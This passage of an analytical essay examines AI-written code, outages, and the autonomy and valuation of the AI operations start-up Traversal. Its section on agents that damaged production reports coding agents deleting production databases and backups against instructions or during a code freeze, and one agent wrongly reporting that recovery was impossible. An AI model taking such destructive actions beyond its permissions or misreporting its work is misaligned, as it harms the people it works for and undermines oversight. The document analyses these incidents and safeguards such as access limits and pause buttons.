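incidents from changes = number of changes released × chance that a change causes an incident

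A company that releases twice as many changes, each as safe as before, will have twice as many incidents caused by changes. If nobody understands the code, each change may also be more likely to cause a failure, and each failure may take longer to repair.

### Code written by AI and products that run on AI

Agarwal gave Forbes two examples of the new failures, according to Mullick. In one, an AI system seems to work normally while its underlying model drifts into unintended behavior. In the other, a software update passes its tests and then fails in a situation the developers didn't anticipate.

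Drift is a fault in a product that runs on an AI model, and it can happen even when people wrote all the code. Suppose the online shop uses a model to spot fraudulent orders, and the model starts rejecting honest customers because their shopping habits have changed. No service slows down, no error appears in the logs, and no release came just before the trouble, so an agent that looks for whatever changed first might find nothing.

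Updates that pass their tests and then fail were a problem long before AI wrote code, though AI may make them more common. Engineers writing in ACM Queue, a computing magazine, say that most of the major outages they have seen in three decades were triggered at least partly by a change the system's operators made.

AI tools can also cause an outage by acting on a system directly. Hall mentions that large companies sometimes let them work without a person approving each step. An agent could delete the wrong database even if the shop's code is sound.

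Splunk's *The Hidden Costs of Downtime* (2026) asked technology executives which AI-related problems had caused downtime at their companies. Half named model drift, and the same share named incorrect AI-driven automation. Fewer named bugs from building AI into live systems (29%), attacks on AI systems (26%) or slow responses from models (21%). The list didn't include AI-written code. The answers therefore support Agarwal's claim about products that run on AI, but they don't show whether AI writes worse code. The percentages may also be inflated, because no executive said their company had avoided AI-related downtime, and survey answers are rarely that unanimous.

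Traversal's success stories involve familiar faults. The bank had a slow database, the Cloudways customer had a flood of unwanted traffic, and DigitalOcean had a code change that broke a menu. Traversal doesn't say whether AI wrote that change.

### Twice the changes, and about the same share undone

The best evidence on the amount of code comes from He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. They studied a mid-sized business software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the main version.

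The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after the developer began using AI tools, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same over the same period. Pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers attribute at least a 1.5-fold rise to AI, and possibly all of the increase. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces.

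This company had unlimited budgets for AI tools and strong pressure to use them, so most others have probably seen smaller gains. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects begun since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller rise could be due to chance. Banks and other large enterprises tend to depend on old systems, so AI may be changing their most important code more slowly than Traversal's argument implies.

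Reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier one, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. But the number of reverts per developer rose to an estimated 1.4 times the old level, while pull requests of all kinds rose to 1.8 times. For example, a developer who used to submit 500 changes a year, 10 of them reverts, would now submit 900, 14 of them reverts. The share falls from 2% to 1.6%, but colleagues have four more bad changes to deal with.

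Reverts are also a poor way to count incidents:

- **Engineers often fix a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one.** Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests as a whole. Some of these may have repaired faults in new AI-written code, and others may have cleared a backlog of old bugs. He and colleagues had no records that would separate the two.
- **Engineers can end an outage without a revert.** Rolling back a release restores the old version on the servers, but the faulty change can stay in the shared code.
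- **Some failures have no single change to undo.** Two teams can each make a harmless change, and the combination can break the site.
- **Not every revert follows a failure.** A team may undo a feature because customers disliked it.

He and colleagues also found that in the 14 days after merging an AI-written change, developers were about as likely to submit a new feature for the same project as a bug fix. The researchers seem right to treat all this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and they acknowledge that their measures miss incidents. Other research they review is mixed. A study of open-source projects that adopted the coding tool Cursor found that their code became more complex, while a controlled experiment found that AI-assisted code was no harder for other developers to change.

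Some of the extra code may never reach users. Suppose AI raised a company's coding activity by 180% but its software releases by only 30%. If failures depended only on the number of releases, they would also rise by about 30%. But each release could contain about 2.2 times as much work as before (2.8 ÷ 1.3). Failures in large releases are harder to diagnose because more things changed at once.

Surveys can cover many more companies than case studies, but they depend on what people notice and remember. DORA, Google's research program on software teams, asks developers how AI has affected their ability to write code over the last three months, according to its *Survey Questions*. A developer could truthfully answer "extremely improved" even if the code causes problems that a colleague on another team has to fix at night.

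In Splunk's survey, 31% of technology leaders said downtime had become more frequent, 10% said less frequent and 59% said about the same. Reliability has apparently got somewhat worse on balance, but most companies haven't noticed a change during a period when AI took over much of the coding. Of those using AI to manage downtime, 56% said it had reduced their overall risk.

AI-written code also can't account for every kind of outage. Splunk attributes 43% of incidents to networks and similar equipment, 32% to cybersecurity and 24% to applications and the machines they run on. If AI-written code affected only the last group and raised its incidents by half, the total would rise by 12%. The effect could be larger, since software also runs networks. Still, a company could have far more faulty code and only a modest increase in outages.

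### Who still reads the code?

Agarwal's claim that nobody has context has better support. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. The share of pull requests that at least one human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%.

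The number of unreviewed changes has grown faster than their share because the company also makes more changes overall. Of every 100 changes it used to make, about 11 had no human review. It now makes about 310 changes for every 100 it made before, and about 99 of those have no human review. If AI also wrote those 99, possibly nobody at the company has read them closely.

Evidence from open-source projects is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers AI projects at 224 organizations. Humans reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 points lower for those that did. But the gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so a few very active people probably account for it. Among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many coding agents at once, the rate fell from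 about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Such agents were not yet in use in early 2024, so these contributors were already getting less review than others.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source changes made by a person and an AI together close without any explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of a project got their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. This is surprising because newcomers know the code least.

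AI may catch mistakes in code review about as well as a tired colleague who approves changes without comment. But review also spreads knowledge. An engineer who has read a change can recall it months later when something fails, and when AI does the review, no one gains that memory. Incidents would then last longer, which a count of reverts would not measure.

Engineers can use AI to regain some understanding of code when they need it. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers said they used AI to understand pull requests or guide their reviews. An on-call engineer could also use it to understand a change that nobody had read. This supports using AI in incident response generally, but not Traversal in particular, because general coding agents can also explain code and did well on the public tests of diagnosis.

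### The outages of November 2026

Several failures in mid-November seemed to fit the idea that AI was making software fragile. Microsoft's email and workplace tools went down worldwide. A fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours, the longest nationwide halt in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA) had problems within days, according to AP's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026).

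The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that "bad actors like cybercriminals" had caused them. That doesn't rule out AI-written code, because bugs in it could cause unrelated outages without an attacker. Microsoft, however, said its outage hadn't stemmed from AI. The updated story by Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) adds a cyberattack that breached an unclassified CIA system, but this was separate from the outages.

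AP describes an indirect connection between AI and outages. AI tools are finding security flaws in existing software, and companies are racing to patch them before hackers can use them. A hurried patch changes a live system and can break something else. The director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to this kind of patching. Barmann (2026), in *Why AI Is Likely to Lead, Indirectly, to More Tech Outages*, expects many more such outages in the coming months.

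In this account, AI makes software less reliable by finding old mistakes, many of them presumably human, faster than companies can safely correct them. In the formula above, both the number of changes and the risk of each one go up, because engineers have less time to test. This would be good for Traversal's business, but the company makes a different argument. The timing of the outages, all in the same week, isn't enough reason to apply this account to every one of them. Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, finds it scarier that the outages weren't attacks.

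A fault can also stay hidden for months. Microsoft partly blamed a global outage on a failed server upgrade, which it traced to a "latent defect" in a network fix that it had begun installing months earlier, over the summer. A researcher who checked that fix after 14 days would have counted it as a success.

### Do 42% of developers use AI for most of their code?

According to TrustList, Traversal cited two outside figures to explain the demand for its product. One is that 42% of developers now use AI to write most of their code. TrustList doesn't name the survey this came from, and the two most likely sources both measured something else.

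Sonar, which sells software that checks code for faults, surveyed developers in October 2025 and found that AI accounted for 42% of the code they committed, or saved to a project's shared record. This figure doesn't show what share of developers use AI for most of their code. That share could be zero, if AI wrote 42% of each developer's code, or 42%, if AI wrote all the code of 42% of developers and none of the others', and everyone wrote the same amount.

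Sonar's sample is also fairly small and not random. Its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) gives 1,149 responses from around the world. Sonar invited members of its own user forum to take part (*Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!*), and people who use a code checker may be unusually careful about code. Only 48% of respondents said they always verify AI-written code before committing it. Sonar reports that its customers were 44% less likely than other developers to have outages caused by such code. So some developers blame outages on AI-written code, but the comparison doesn't show how many, or whether Sonar's product caused the difference.

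JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) is a better source. JetBrains makes programming tools, so it also has an interest in the subject, but it surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026, set quotas by region and adjusted the results to limit the influence of its own customers. On average, developers said that agents had fully written about 47% of their code in the previous month. About 22% relied on agents for more than 80% of their code. The 42% figure appears in these results only as the share of developers above that 80% mark among those whose main tool is OpenAI's Codex.

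These answers are estimates too. Respondents chose from ranges such as 21% to 40%, and the averages for fully AI-written, AI-assisted and handwritten code add up to 112%. Still, Traversal's figure may be roughly right. If 22% of developers are above 80% and the average is 47%, another fifth could easily be between 50% and 80%.

### What the $600 billion includes

The other figure is that unplanned outages cost the Global 2000, a Forbes list of the world's largest companies, $600 billion in 2026. It evidently comes from Splunk's report, which uses the same number for the same companies. One of Traversal's web pages still had $400 billion, which matches the report's previous edition, Oxford Economics' *The hidden costs of downtime* (2024).

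Oxford Economics, a consulting firm, surveyed 2,000 executives in technology, finance and marketing. It calculated each respondent's downtime costs as a percentage of company revenue and took the median for each country. It then applied each country's median to the 2025 revenue of every Global 2000 company based there. If a country's median were 0.5%, for example, a company with $40 billion in revenue would add $200 million to the total.

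Using the median keeps a few extreme answers from distorting the result. But the answers are executives' estimates, not figures from company accounts, and probably few marketing executives know what their company spends on restoring backups. The definition of downtime is also very broad, since it includes important systems that are merely slow. At Splunk's average cost of $15,000 a minute, $300 million a year per company equals about 333 hours of downtime, or nearly two weeks. That total is believable if it includes slow systems, but not if it counts only complete outages.

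In the Splunk survey behind Traversal's headline figure, outages cost an average of just over $900,000 an hour. Agarwal told Hall that the often-quoted $2 million an hour is now only a starting point for large enterprises. That may be true of a major outage at a very large company, but it's more than twice the survey's average.

Splunk sells observability tools and so benefits from a large number, as Traversal does. It presents the 50% rise since 2024 as a sign that downtime is becoming more expensive across the board. The detailed costs show something narrower:

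| Average cost per company | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lost revenue | $49 million | $95 million |
| Regulatory fines | $22 million | $51 million |
| Ransomware and extortion payments | $19 million | $54 million |
| Everything else | $111 million | $106 million |
| Total of the items | $201 million | $306 million |

Fines and payments to criminals account for $64 million of the $105 million increase, or about 61%. Companies pay ransoms because someone broke in and locked their files, so finding a slow database sooner wouldn't reduce those payments. Oxford Economics' *The Hidden Costs of Downtime 2026* (2026) describes its subject as downtime "triggered by cybersecurity incidents", although Splunk attributes only about a third of incidents to that cause.

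Shorter outages would most clearly reduce lost revenue, lost productivity, overtime and the penalties companies pay for missing their availability promises. Together these cost $143 million per company, or about $286 billion for all 2,000. The survey doesn't show how much of that, if any, comes from AI-written code. Human error tops Splunk's list of causes, but the survey doesn't separate mistakes in code that people wrote from mistakes in code they accepted from an AI.

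## How much repair work should the agents do without approval?

Traversal borrows a scale from self-driving cars to describe how much of the work AI does without people. Traversal's *Introducing Self-Driving Production* gives six levels:

| Level | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Shows data | Everything, sometimes with 50 engineers in a chat channel at 3 a.m. |
| L1 | Fires alerts at fixed limits and runs prewritten procedures for familiar failures | Handle anything new |
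| L2 | Condenses logs and drafts postmortems with a language model | Direct the investigation |
| L3 | Investigates within one area, such as Kubernetes | Handle failures that cross areas |
| L4 | Investigates across the whole production environment | Control critical decisions, including repairs |
| L5 | Detects, diagnoses, repairs and verifies | Read a summary in the morning |

Traversal places its customers at L4, its own systems at L5, and most competitors at L2. WorkOS's *Self-driving production* (2026), an interview with Agarwal, points out that the scale is Traversal's own analogy, not an industry standard.

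Google's scale, described by Papapanagiotou and colleagues, separates investigating a failure from approving a repair and carrying it out. At L1, software investigates and people do the rest. At L2 it carries out repairs that a person has approved, at L3 it acts alone in well-defined situations, and at L4 it can work through a series of repairs for an unfamiliar failure. A customer that has switched off all of Traversal's repair tools could still be at L4 on Traversal's scale, but would be at L1 on Google's. Google's scale is more useful to a company deciding what to permit, because Traversal's mostly measures how widely the software can investigate.

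### Is anyone at L5 yet?

When Traversal's software finds a fault in the company's own systems, it passes the diagnosis to a coding agent, which writes a fix, tests it and opens a pull request. After the release, Traversal's software checks whether the readings have returned to normal. Traversal says this happens "with no engineer in the loop", but writes in the same post, "Engineers still review every PR". In August, product manager Eric Schwartz said that a fix "just needs a human review", according to WorkOS's *Eric Schwartz on what it takes to run an AI SRE* (2026). An engineer who has to approve every change is in the loop, so these repairs are at L4 by Traversal's definition and L2 by Google's.

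Agarwal told Hall in April that some customers already let Traversal repair their systems with no human involved. A month later, Traversal still described its customers as being at L4. Both statements could be true if those customers allow only minor repairs. But Traversal's home page gives Cloudways as its example of self-healing that works "automatically", and Cloudways customers have to click to approve each fix.

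Schwartz describes permission as a setting that customers loosen over time. A new customer may disable the action tools. Later the agent asks before opening a pull request, and later still it opens one unprompted and a person reviews it. Customers skip the asking stage almost immediately for changes that make alerts less noisy, because hardly anyone reads the noisy alert channels. This is risky because if a change silences a useful alert, nobody will notice until a failure occurs and no alarm goes off.

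### How a read-only product can repair things

In May, Traversal said it had read-only access to every tool it connects to, but it also listed self-healing as a product. The two are compatible because the investigating software can only read, and a separate coding agent with permission to propose code changes writes the fix. Datadog's *Remediate issues* describes the same arrangement, with one agent that diagnoses and another that opens pull requests.

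This arrangement prevents a mistaken investigation from changing production directly, and the pull request gives people a chance to stop a bad fix. But the read-only limit applies only to the investigating software. If a company merged the coding agent's pull requests automatically, a fix based on a wrong diagnosis could still reach production.

A pull request also can't restart a service or block an internet address. Those repairs require permission to act on the live machines. Traversal now advertises "read-only by default" on its home page, which suggests that customers can grant more access.

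### Four actions and their risks

The risk of a repair depends on whether engineers can undo it, how far the damage can spread and how soon a mistake shows:

| Action | Can engineers undo it? | How far can damage spread? | When does a mistake show? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing a cause | Yes, but not the time they lost | As far as the actions of anyone who believes it | When the repair fails |
| Restarting a service | Mostly, but unsaved work and evidence in memory are gone | To services that call it, and further if every copy restarts at once | Usually within minutes |
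| Rolling back a release | Usually, unless the data has changed format | To everything that changed since the older version | Minutes for a crash, possibly weeks for a lost security fix |
| Changing code | Usually, but not its effects on stored data | Anywhere the code runs | Minutes to months |

An agent that only proposes a cause changes nothing in production itself, but its advice can still contribute to an outage, even when a person makes the final decision. By Amazon's account, before an outage at its online store in early 2026, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and the company's systems then let the engineer's error spread further than it should have. Amazon also says that none of its recent store outages involved AI-written code. An internal document had originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern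 of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before staff met to discuss the incidents, according to the Financial Times, as Fortune (2026) reports.

Rollbacks are becoming riskier as companies release more code. If engineers have made 30 changes since the last good version and one is faulty, a rollback also removes the other 29, which may include security patches. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call this the "Intervening Pull Request Problem" and recommend feature flags, which are switches that turn off one part of a program without replacing the rest.

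A simple comparison shows when an agent should act alone:

chance the repair is right × cost of waiting for approval > chance it is wrong × damage a reviewer would prevent

Suppose an outage costs the online shop $1,000 a minute, and an engineer needs 15 minutes to wake up and check the agent's proposal, so waiting costs $15,000. Suppose also that the agent is right 82% of the time, as in Traversal's pilot, and that an unnecessary restart does $5,000 of damage. Restarting the service without approval then saves an average of $12,300 and does an average of $900 of damage, so the agent should restart it.

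If a wrong repair could destroy $2 million worth of customer data, the average damage rises to $360,000, and the agent would have to be right about 99.3% of the time to justify acting alone. If a sleepy engineer reviewing the repair would catch only half of the mistakes, the requirement falls to about 98.5%. Traversal says accuracy "earns the right to operate at L5", but the accuracy required depends on the repair. A company could sensibly let an agent restart services on its own at 82% accuracy and still forbid it to delete anything on its own at 98%.

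### When "back to baseline" misleads

Traversal considers a repair complete when the system returns to its normal readings, or baseline. This can be wrong when the fault is a memory leak, in which a program keeps claiming memory and fails to release memory it has finished using.

Suppose the shop's checkout service has 8 gigabytes (GB) of memory and needs 2 GB when it starts. A bug in a new release leaks 0.25 GB an hour, so the remaining 6 GB fill up in 24 hours:

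1. **Monday, 6 p.m.:** Memory is full and customers can't pay. The agent correctly blames a shortage of memory and restarts the service.
2. **Monday, 6:02 p.m.:** Memory use is back to 2 GB and payments work. Every reading matches the baseline, so the agent closes the incident.
3. **Monday, 6:12 p.m.:** Memory has risen by about 0.04 GB, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation. A second check would also pass.
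4. **Tuesday, 6 p.m.:** Memory is full again.

After a week, the agent has closed all seven incidents in two minutes each. Its success rate and MTTR are excellent, but the bug causing the leak is still there. If a sale doubles the traffic and the leak grows in proportion, the service will fail every 12 hours instead of every 24.

Restarting the service was the right mitigation, but the agent was wrong to treat it as a repair. Google's AI Operator could make the same mistake because it also finishes when the alert clears.

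A better check would look at the trend as well as the current reading. To catch slow drifts, Anthropic recommends a set of rules from a 1956 quality control handbook. One of them flags eight readings in a row above the average. With hourly readings and an average from before the leak, this rule would flag the checkout service by 2 a.m. on Tuesday, 16 hours before it failed again.

But the average has to come from before the leak, and Traversal's software keeps updating its baseline for each time of day. After a few weeks of restarts at 6 p.m., it might classify nearly full memory at 5 p.m. as normal. Counting restarts is a simpler safeguard. If an agent has restarted the same service three times in a week, it should have to open a ticket for an engineer, even if every restart worked.

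### AI agents that damaged production

The best-documented accidents involve coding agents rather than AI SRE products. They are relevant because Traversal's repairs also depend on a coding agent, and because in at least two of the accidents the agent was trying to fix something.

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted software investor Jason Lemkin's production database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. The agent reported that a rollback wouldn't work, but Lemkin recovered the data manually, as Fortune (2025) reports. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never be possible. The company separated development and production databases, improved its rollback systems and began building a mode in which the agent can only plan.

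In a disputed case from December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let its Kiro coding tool resolve an issue "without intervention", according to a Financial Times source quoted in PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI*. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a customer-facing system was interrupted for 13 hours, according to The Standard's summary of the Financial Times report.

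Amazon calls the interruption brief and blames "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls. It says the problem affected only a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. It also denies the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage. AWS told The Stack that Kiro requests authorization by default, but that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon now requires a second person to review access to production.

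Amazon didn't address the reported deletion in its reply, and the two accounts may largely describe the same event. The agent's judgment matters as well as its permissions. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have done the same damage, but few engineers would respond to a routine problem by deleting the whole environment.

The clearest case came on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. A Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database and its backups in nine seconds, with one request to the cloud provider Railway, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent had been working on a test system when it ran into a problem with login credentials. It tried to fix this on its own, using an access token that was meant for a limited purpose but carried broad permissions, according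 to Techzine. Its written instructions prohibited destructive commands unless someone asked for them, according to *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026).

The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, helped restore data within an hour of joining the public online discussion.

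Newer models haven't ended these accidents. According to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's production database for a test copy in July 2026 and wiped it, and backups restored only part of the data. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) describes an agent that reportedly deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality show's upcoming season in October, though that case didn't involve a live software service.

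Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker's help. Cyera sells data security, so it benefits from a high count. Estimating how risky agents are also requires the number of tasks they completed safely, which must be far larger.

These cases suggest that written instructions are a weak safeguard, since the agents at Replit and PocketOS both acted against them. Limits on access are much stronger. Google doesn't let its agents use their developers' credentials. To divert traffic, an agent has to send a request to a separate control system, which simulates the action, checks that it relates to an open incident and looks for other repairs in progress. If the risk seems high, the system sends the request to a person. Engineers also have a "Red Button" that pauses every agent at once. Outsiders can influence the text that agents read in logs,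 so these limits need to work even when an agent has drawn the wrong conclusion. Backups also need to be stored where the agent's credentials can't be used to reach them.

### Night-time failures and too many approvals

Requiring approval adds little delay when someone is awake to give it. In the Cloudways example, the customer approved the fix about a minute after the agent proposed it. At 3 a.m., approval might have taken hours, and the website would have stayed slow until then. Traversal promises that at L5, engineers will sleep through the incident and read about it in the morning.

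The volume of alerts is another argument for autonomy. PepsiCo's 500,000 alerts a month come to about one every five seconds. Most need no repair, but if 1% led to a proposed fix, engineers would have to review about seven an hour, day and night, and they would probably stop reading them carefully. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn of this "rubber-stamping" in code review. Requiring approval for every small repair can therefore make engineers' review of dangerous ones less reliable.

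Customers differ on whether they want agents to make repairs without approval. Traversal says most customers are ready to let the agents run after three months, and Agarwal told WorkOS that moving from L4 to L5 is about 80% change management and 20% technology. Cloudways' customers seem more cautious. Ayaz Ahmed Khan, a senior engineering director at its parent company, DigitalOcean, told webhosting.today in June that customers don't always apply a fix right away, because they want to check it or don't yet trust automated repair. Some want automatic fixes for common problems, and others specifically refuse them.

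Their caution is partly a problem of change management, but it also has a technical basis. On SREGym, agents sometimes diagnosed a problem correctly but failed to repair it. Google has run AI Operator on thousands of incidents but lets it act alone only on minor ones. Its white paper shows one success and one failure but gives no overall success rate, so it's hard to tell how well even this limited autonomy works.

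### Who can take over when the agent fails?

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a longer-term drawback of automation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and other automated systems. Automation takes over the routine work that keeps people skilled and leaves them the problems that the designers couldn't automate. When the automation fails, an operator with little practice has to handle an unusually difficult situation. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because people so rarely have to step in.

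If an on-call engineer handles 50 incidents a year and agents start resolving 90% of them, the engineer is left with the five that the agents couldn't solve. If AI also writes the company's code, the engineer will learn little about the system from building or repairing it.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues disagree, writing that it is "counterproductive" to artificially preserve manual repair skills that can't keep up with the scale of the work, and that engineers should design safety limits for agents instead. This is reasonable for work that agents do reliably, since few people regret that engineers no longer restart servers by hand. But AI Operator hands an incident to an engineer when it can't find the cause, and someone has to know when to press the Red Button. Both tasks require judgment that engineers have traditionally gained by handling incidents.

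Google's 2016 book on site reliability engineering, by contrast, called too little operational work a "treacherous enemy" and recommended that every engineer be on call at least once or twice a quarter. It also described rehearsals in which one engineer acts out a past outage and another tries to solve it. Neither Google nor Traversal has published figures on whether engineers who work with agents get worse at solving incidents alone.

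A company could find out by hiding the agent's diagnosis from the on-call engineer in, say, one of every ten minor incidents until the engineer had reached a conclusion. Those incidents would take a little longer to resolve, but engineers would stay in practice and the company would learn how often they outperform the agent.

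## What would justify a $1 billion valuation?

The reports of Traversal's round don't say whether the $1 billion includes the $120 million investors put in. If it does, as is usual, the company was worth $880 million before the deal and the investors now own 12% of it. If it doesn't, the company is now worth $1.12 billion.

### Why the newest shares are worth more than the rest

Venture capital firms nearly always buy preferred shares, while founders and employees hold common shares. If another company buys the start-up, preferred shareholders can usually either get their original investment back before common shareholders receive anything or take their percentage of the sale price. Traversal hasn't published its terms, but if they are standard and someone buys the company for $500 million, the Series B investors' 12% would come to $60 million, so they would take back their $120 million instead.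 The other 88% of the shares would split the remaining $380 million, and each share would receive 43% of the Series B share price.

With this protection, investors can agree to a high headline price without believing that the company is worth it. Suppose the Series B investors are first in line and expect one of three outcomes:

| Sale price of the company | Chance | Series B investors receive |
|---|---|---|
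| $2.5 billion | 20% | $300 million (their 12%) |
| $300 million | 40% | $120 million (their money back) |
| $30 million | 40% | $30 million (everything) |

The investors would receive $120 million on average, the same amount they paid. But the company would sell for an average of $632 million, so the $1 billion headline valuation would overstate its worth by 58%.

### Ninefold growth from an unknown base

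Traversal says its ARR has grown ninefold, but Agarwal hasn't disclosed the company's revenue. The reports disagree about how long the growth took. Dina writes that it came "since the start of the year", which works out to about 25% a month over ten months. Mullick writes that it came over the six months before the announcement, which works out to about 44% a month. Either way, ARR has probably grown at least ninefold since January, unless sales shrank in the spring.

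Accounting rules don't define ARR, so start-ups have some freedom in calculating it. A start-up could report a three-month trial at $40,000 a month as $480,000 of ARR, although the customer has agreed to pay only $120,000.

The same growth rate can make $1 billion look reasonable or extravagant, depending on the base. These figures are illustrations, since the real ARR isn't public:

| ARR now | ARR before the ninefold growth | Price as a multiple of ARR | Doublings needed to reach $100 million |
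|---|---|---|---|
| $4 million | $0.4 million | 250 | 4.6 |
| $10 million | $1.1 million | 100 | 3.3 |
| $50 million | $5.6 million | 20 | 1 |

An ARR of $10 million seems more likely than $50 million. Press reports and Traversal's own pages name fewer than ten customers. Even if the company had 20, each would have to pay an average of $2.5 million a year for ARR to reach $50 million. A company with that much ARR would also have a good reason to announce it.

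### What investors paid for similar companies

Resolve AI, a San Francisco start-up, is the closest comparison because its product works much like Traversal's. It builds a map of the customer's systems and sends agents to investigate several possible causes in parallel, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resolve AI raises $125M at $1B valuation to automate application maintenance* (2026). Lightspeed Venture Partners led the $125 million Series A, which valued Resolve AI at $1 billion.

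TechCrunch reported in December 2025 that Resolve's ARR was about $4 million, which would make the price 250 times ARR. Its sources also said that the round had a "multi-tranched structure". SiliconANGLE's *Incident remediation startup Resolve AI reportedly valued at $1B* (2025) explains that this means some shares sold at a lower valuation. For example, if investors bought $60 million of shares at $6 each and $65 million at $10, the headline valuation would use the $10 price, although they paid an average of $7.58 per share. In its February announcement, Resolve AI (2026) calls the round "non-blended", presumably meaning that everyone paid the full price. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the terms changed in between.

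In April, Resolve AI (2026) announced another $40 million at a $1.5 billion valuation. The valuation had risen by half in ten weeks, but investors bought only about 2.7% of the company in the new round, so they risked much less at the higher price. Salesforce's venture arm co-led the round, and Salesforce is a customer, much like American Express at Traversal. In August, Resolve AI (2026) hired Jason Forget as president and first chief revenue officer. It apparently hasn't announced a newer round.

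Two companies in neighboring fields have raised money at valuations above $1 billion. *Early AI darling LangChain is now a unicorn* (Goldman, 2025) reports that LangChain, which makes tools for building AI applications, raised $125 million at a $1.25 billion valuation. The article gives an estimated ARR of $12 million to $16 million, which LangChain called too low. Serval, whose agents handle requests to company IT departments, reached a $1 billion valuation last December in a round that included Sequoia and Redpoint (Serval, 2025). By late October its valuation was $3 billion, according to *Serval raises $150M at $3B valuation* (Riley, 2026).

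| Company | Date | Raised | Valuation | Multiple of reported ARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | October 2025 | $125 million | $1.25 billion | 78 to 104 |
| Serval | December 2025 | $75 million | $1 billion | Unknown |
| Resolve AI | February 2026 | $125 million | $1 billion | About 250 |
| Resolve AI | April 2026 | $40 million | $1.5 billion | Unknown |
| Serval | October 2026 | $150 million | $3 billion | Unknown |
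| Traversal | November 2026 | $120 million | $1 billion | Unknown |

Traversal's valuation is ordinary by these standards. It is a third below Resolve's, which was set seven months earlier. But investors set valuations partly by looking at one another's deals, so if they overpaid for Resolve, they may have overpaid for Traversal for the same reason. The table also leaves out start-ups that tried to raise money at $1 billion and couldn't.

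### How large would Traversal have to become?

Investors need Traversal to become worth far more than $1 billion, because many of the start-ups they back will fail. Suppose they want to triple their $120 million on average, and later rounds dilute their 12% to 9%. If they give Traversal a 50% chance of success and expect nothing back otherwise, then:

0.50 × 0.09 × value on success = $360 million

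Traversal would have to be worth $8 billion if it succeeded, or $20 billion if its chance of success were 20%. If a buyer paid ten times annual revenue, those values would require revenue of $800 million and $2 billion. At $1 million per customer, Traversal would need 800 customers in the first case and 2,000 in the second, which is the number of companies on the Global 2000 list.

In May, Traversal said that the AI SRE market "now stands at over $32 billion", without naming a source. In the same sentence it cited Gartner's estimate that under 5% of enterprises used such tools in 2025. The two figures are inconsistent. Five percent of the Global 2000 is 100 companies, which would each have to spend $320 million a year to reach that total. Even if all 2,000 had bought these tools, they would have to spend an average of $16 million a year. Smaller companies buy them too, but would hardly make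 up the difference.

The $32 billion may be the size of the market for AIOps, the older and broader category of software that applies statistics to telemetry. Expert Market Research's *AIOps Market Report Overview* puts that market at $33.19 billion in 2025. There is no proof that Traversal's figure came from a report like this one, and other estimates of the AIOps market are a fraction of that size.

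The other half of Gartner's forecast, that 85% of enterprises will use AI SRE tools by 2029, has better support. CAST AI's *Download the Gartner Market Guide for AI Site Reliability Engineering Tooling* and IT Brief New Zealand's *Gartner names Komodor key vendor in AI SRE tooling* (2026) give the same figures as Traversal. Gartner's short public summary for a conference session on its *Market Guide for AI Site Reliability Engineering Tooling* doesn't include them.

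But the forecast counts users, not spending. If an observability company adds an investigating agent to its product at no extra charge, every customer that switches it on counts as an adopter of AI SRE. Suppose 85% of the Global 2000, or 1,700 companies, use such tools in 2029, and three-quarters of them use one included in a product they already had. That leaves 425 customers for all the companies that sell AI SRE separately, about half of what Traversal alone would need in the more favorable case above. Traversal would also have to sell to many smaller companies, or charge the large ones more.

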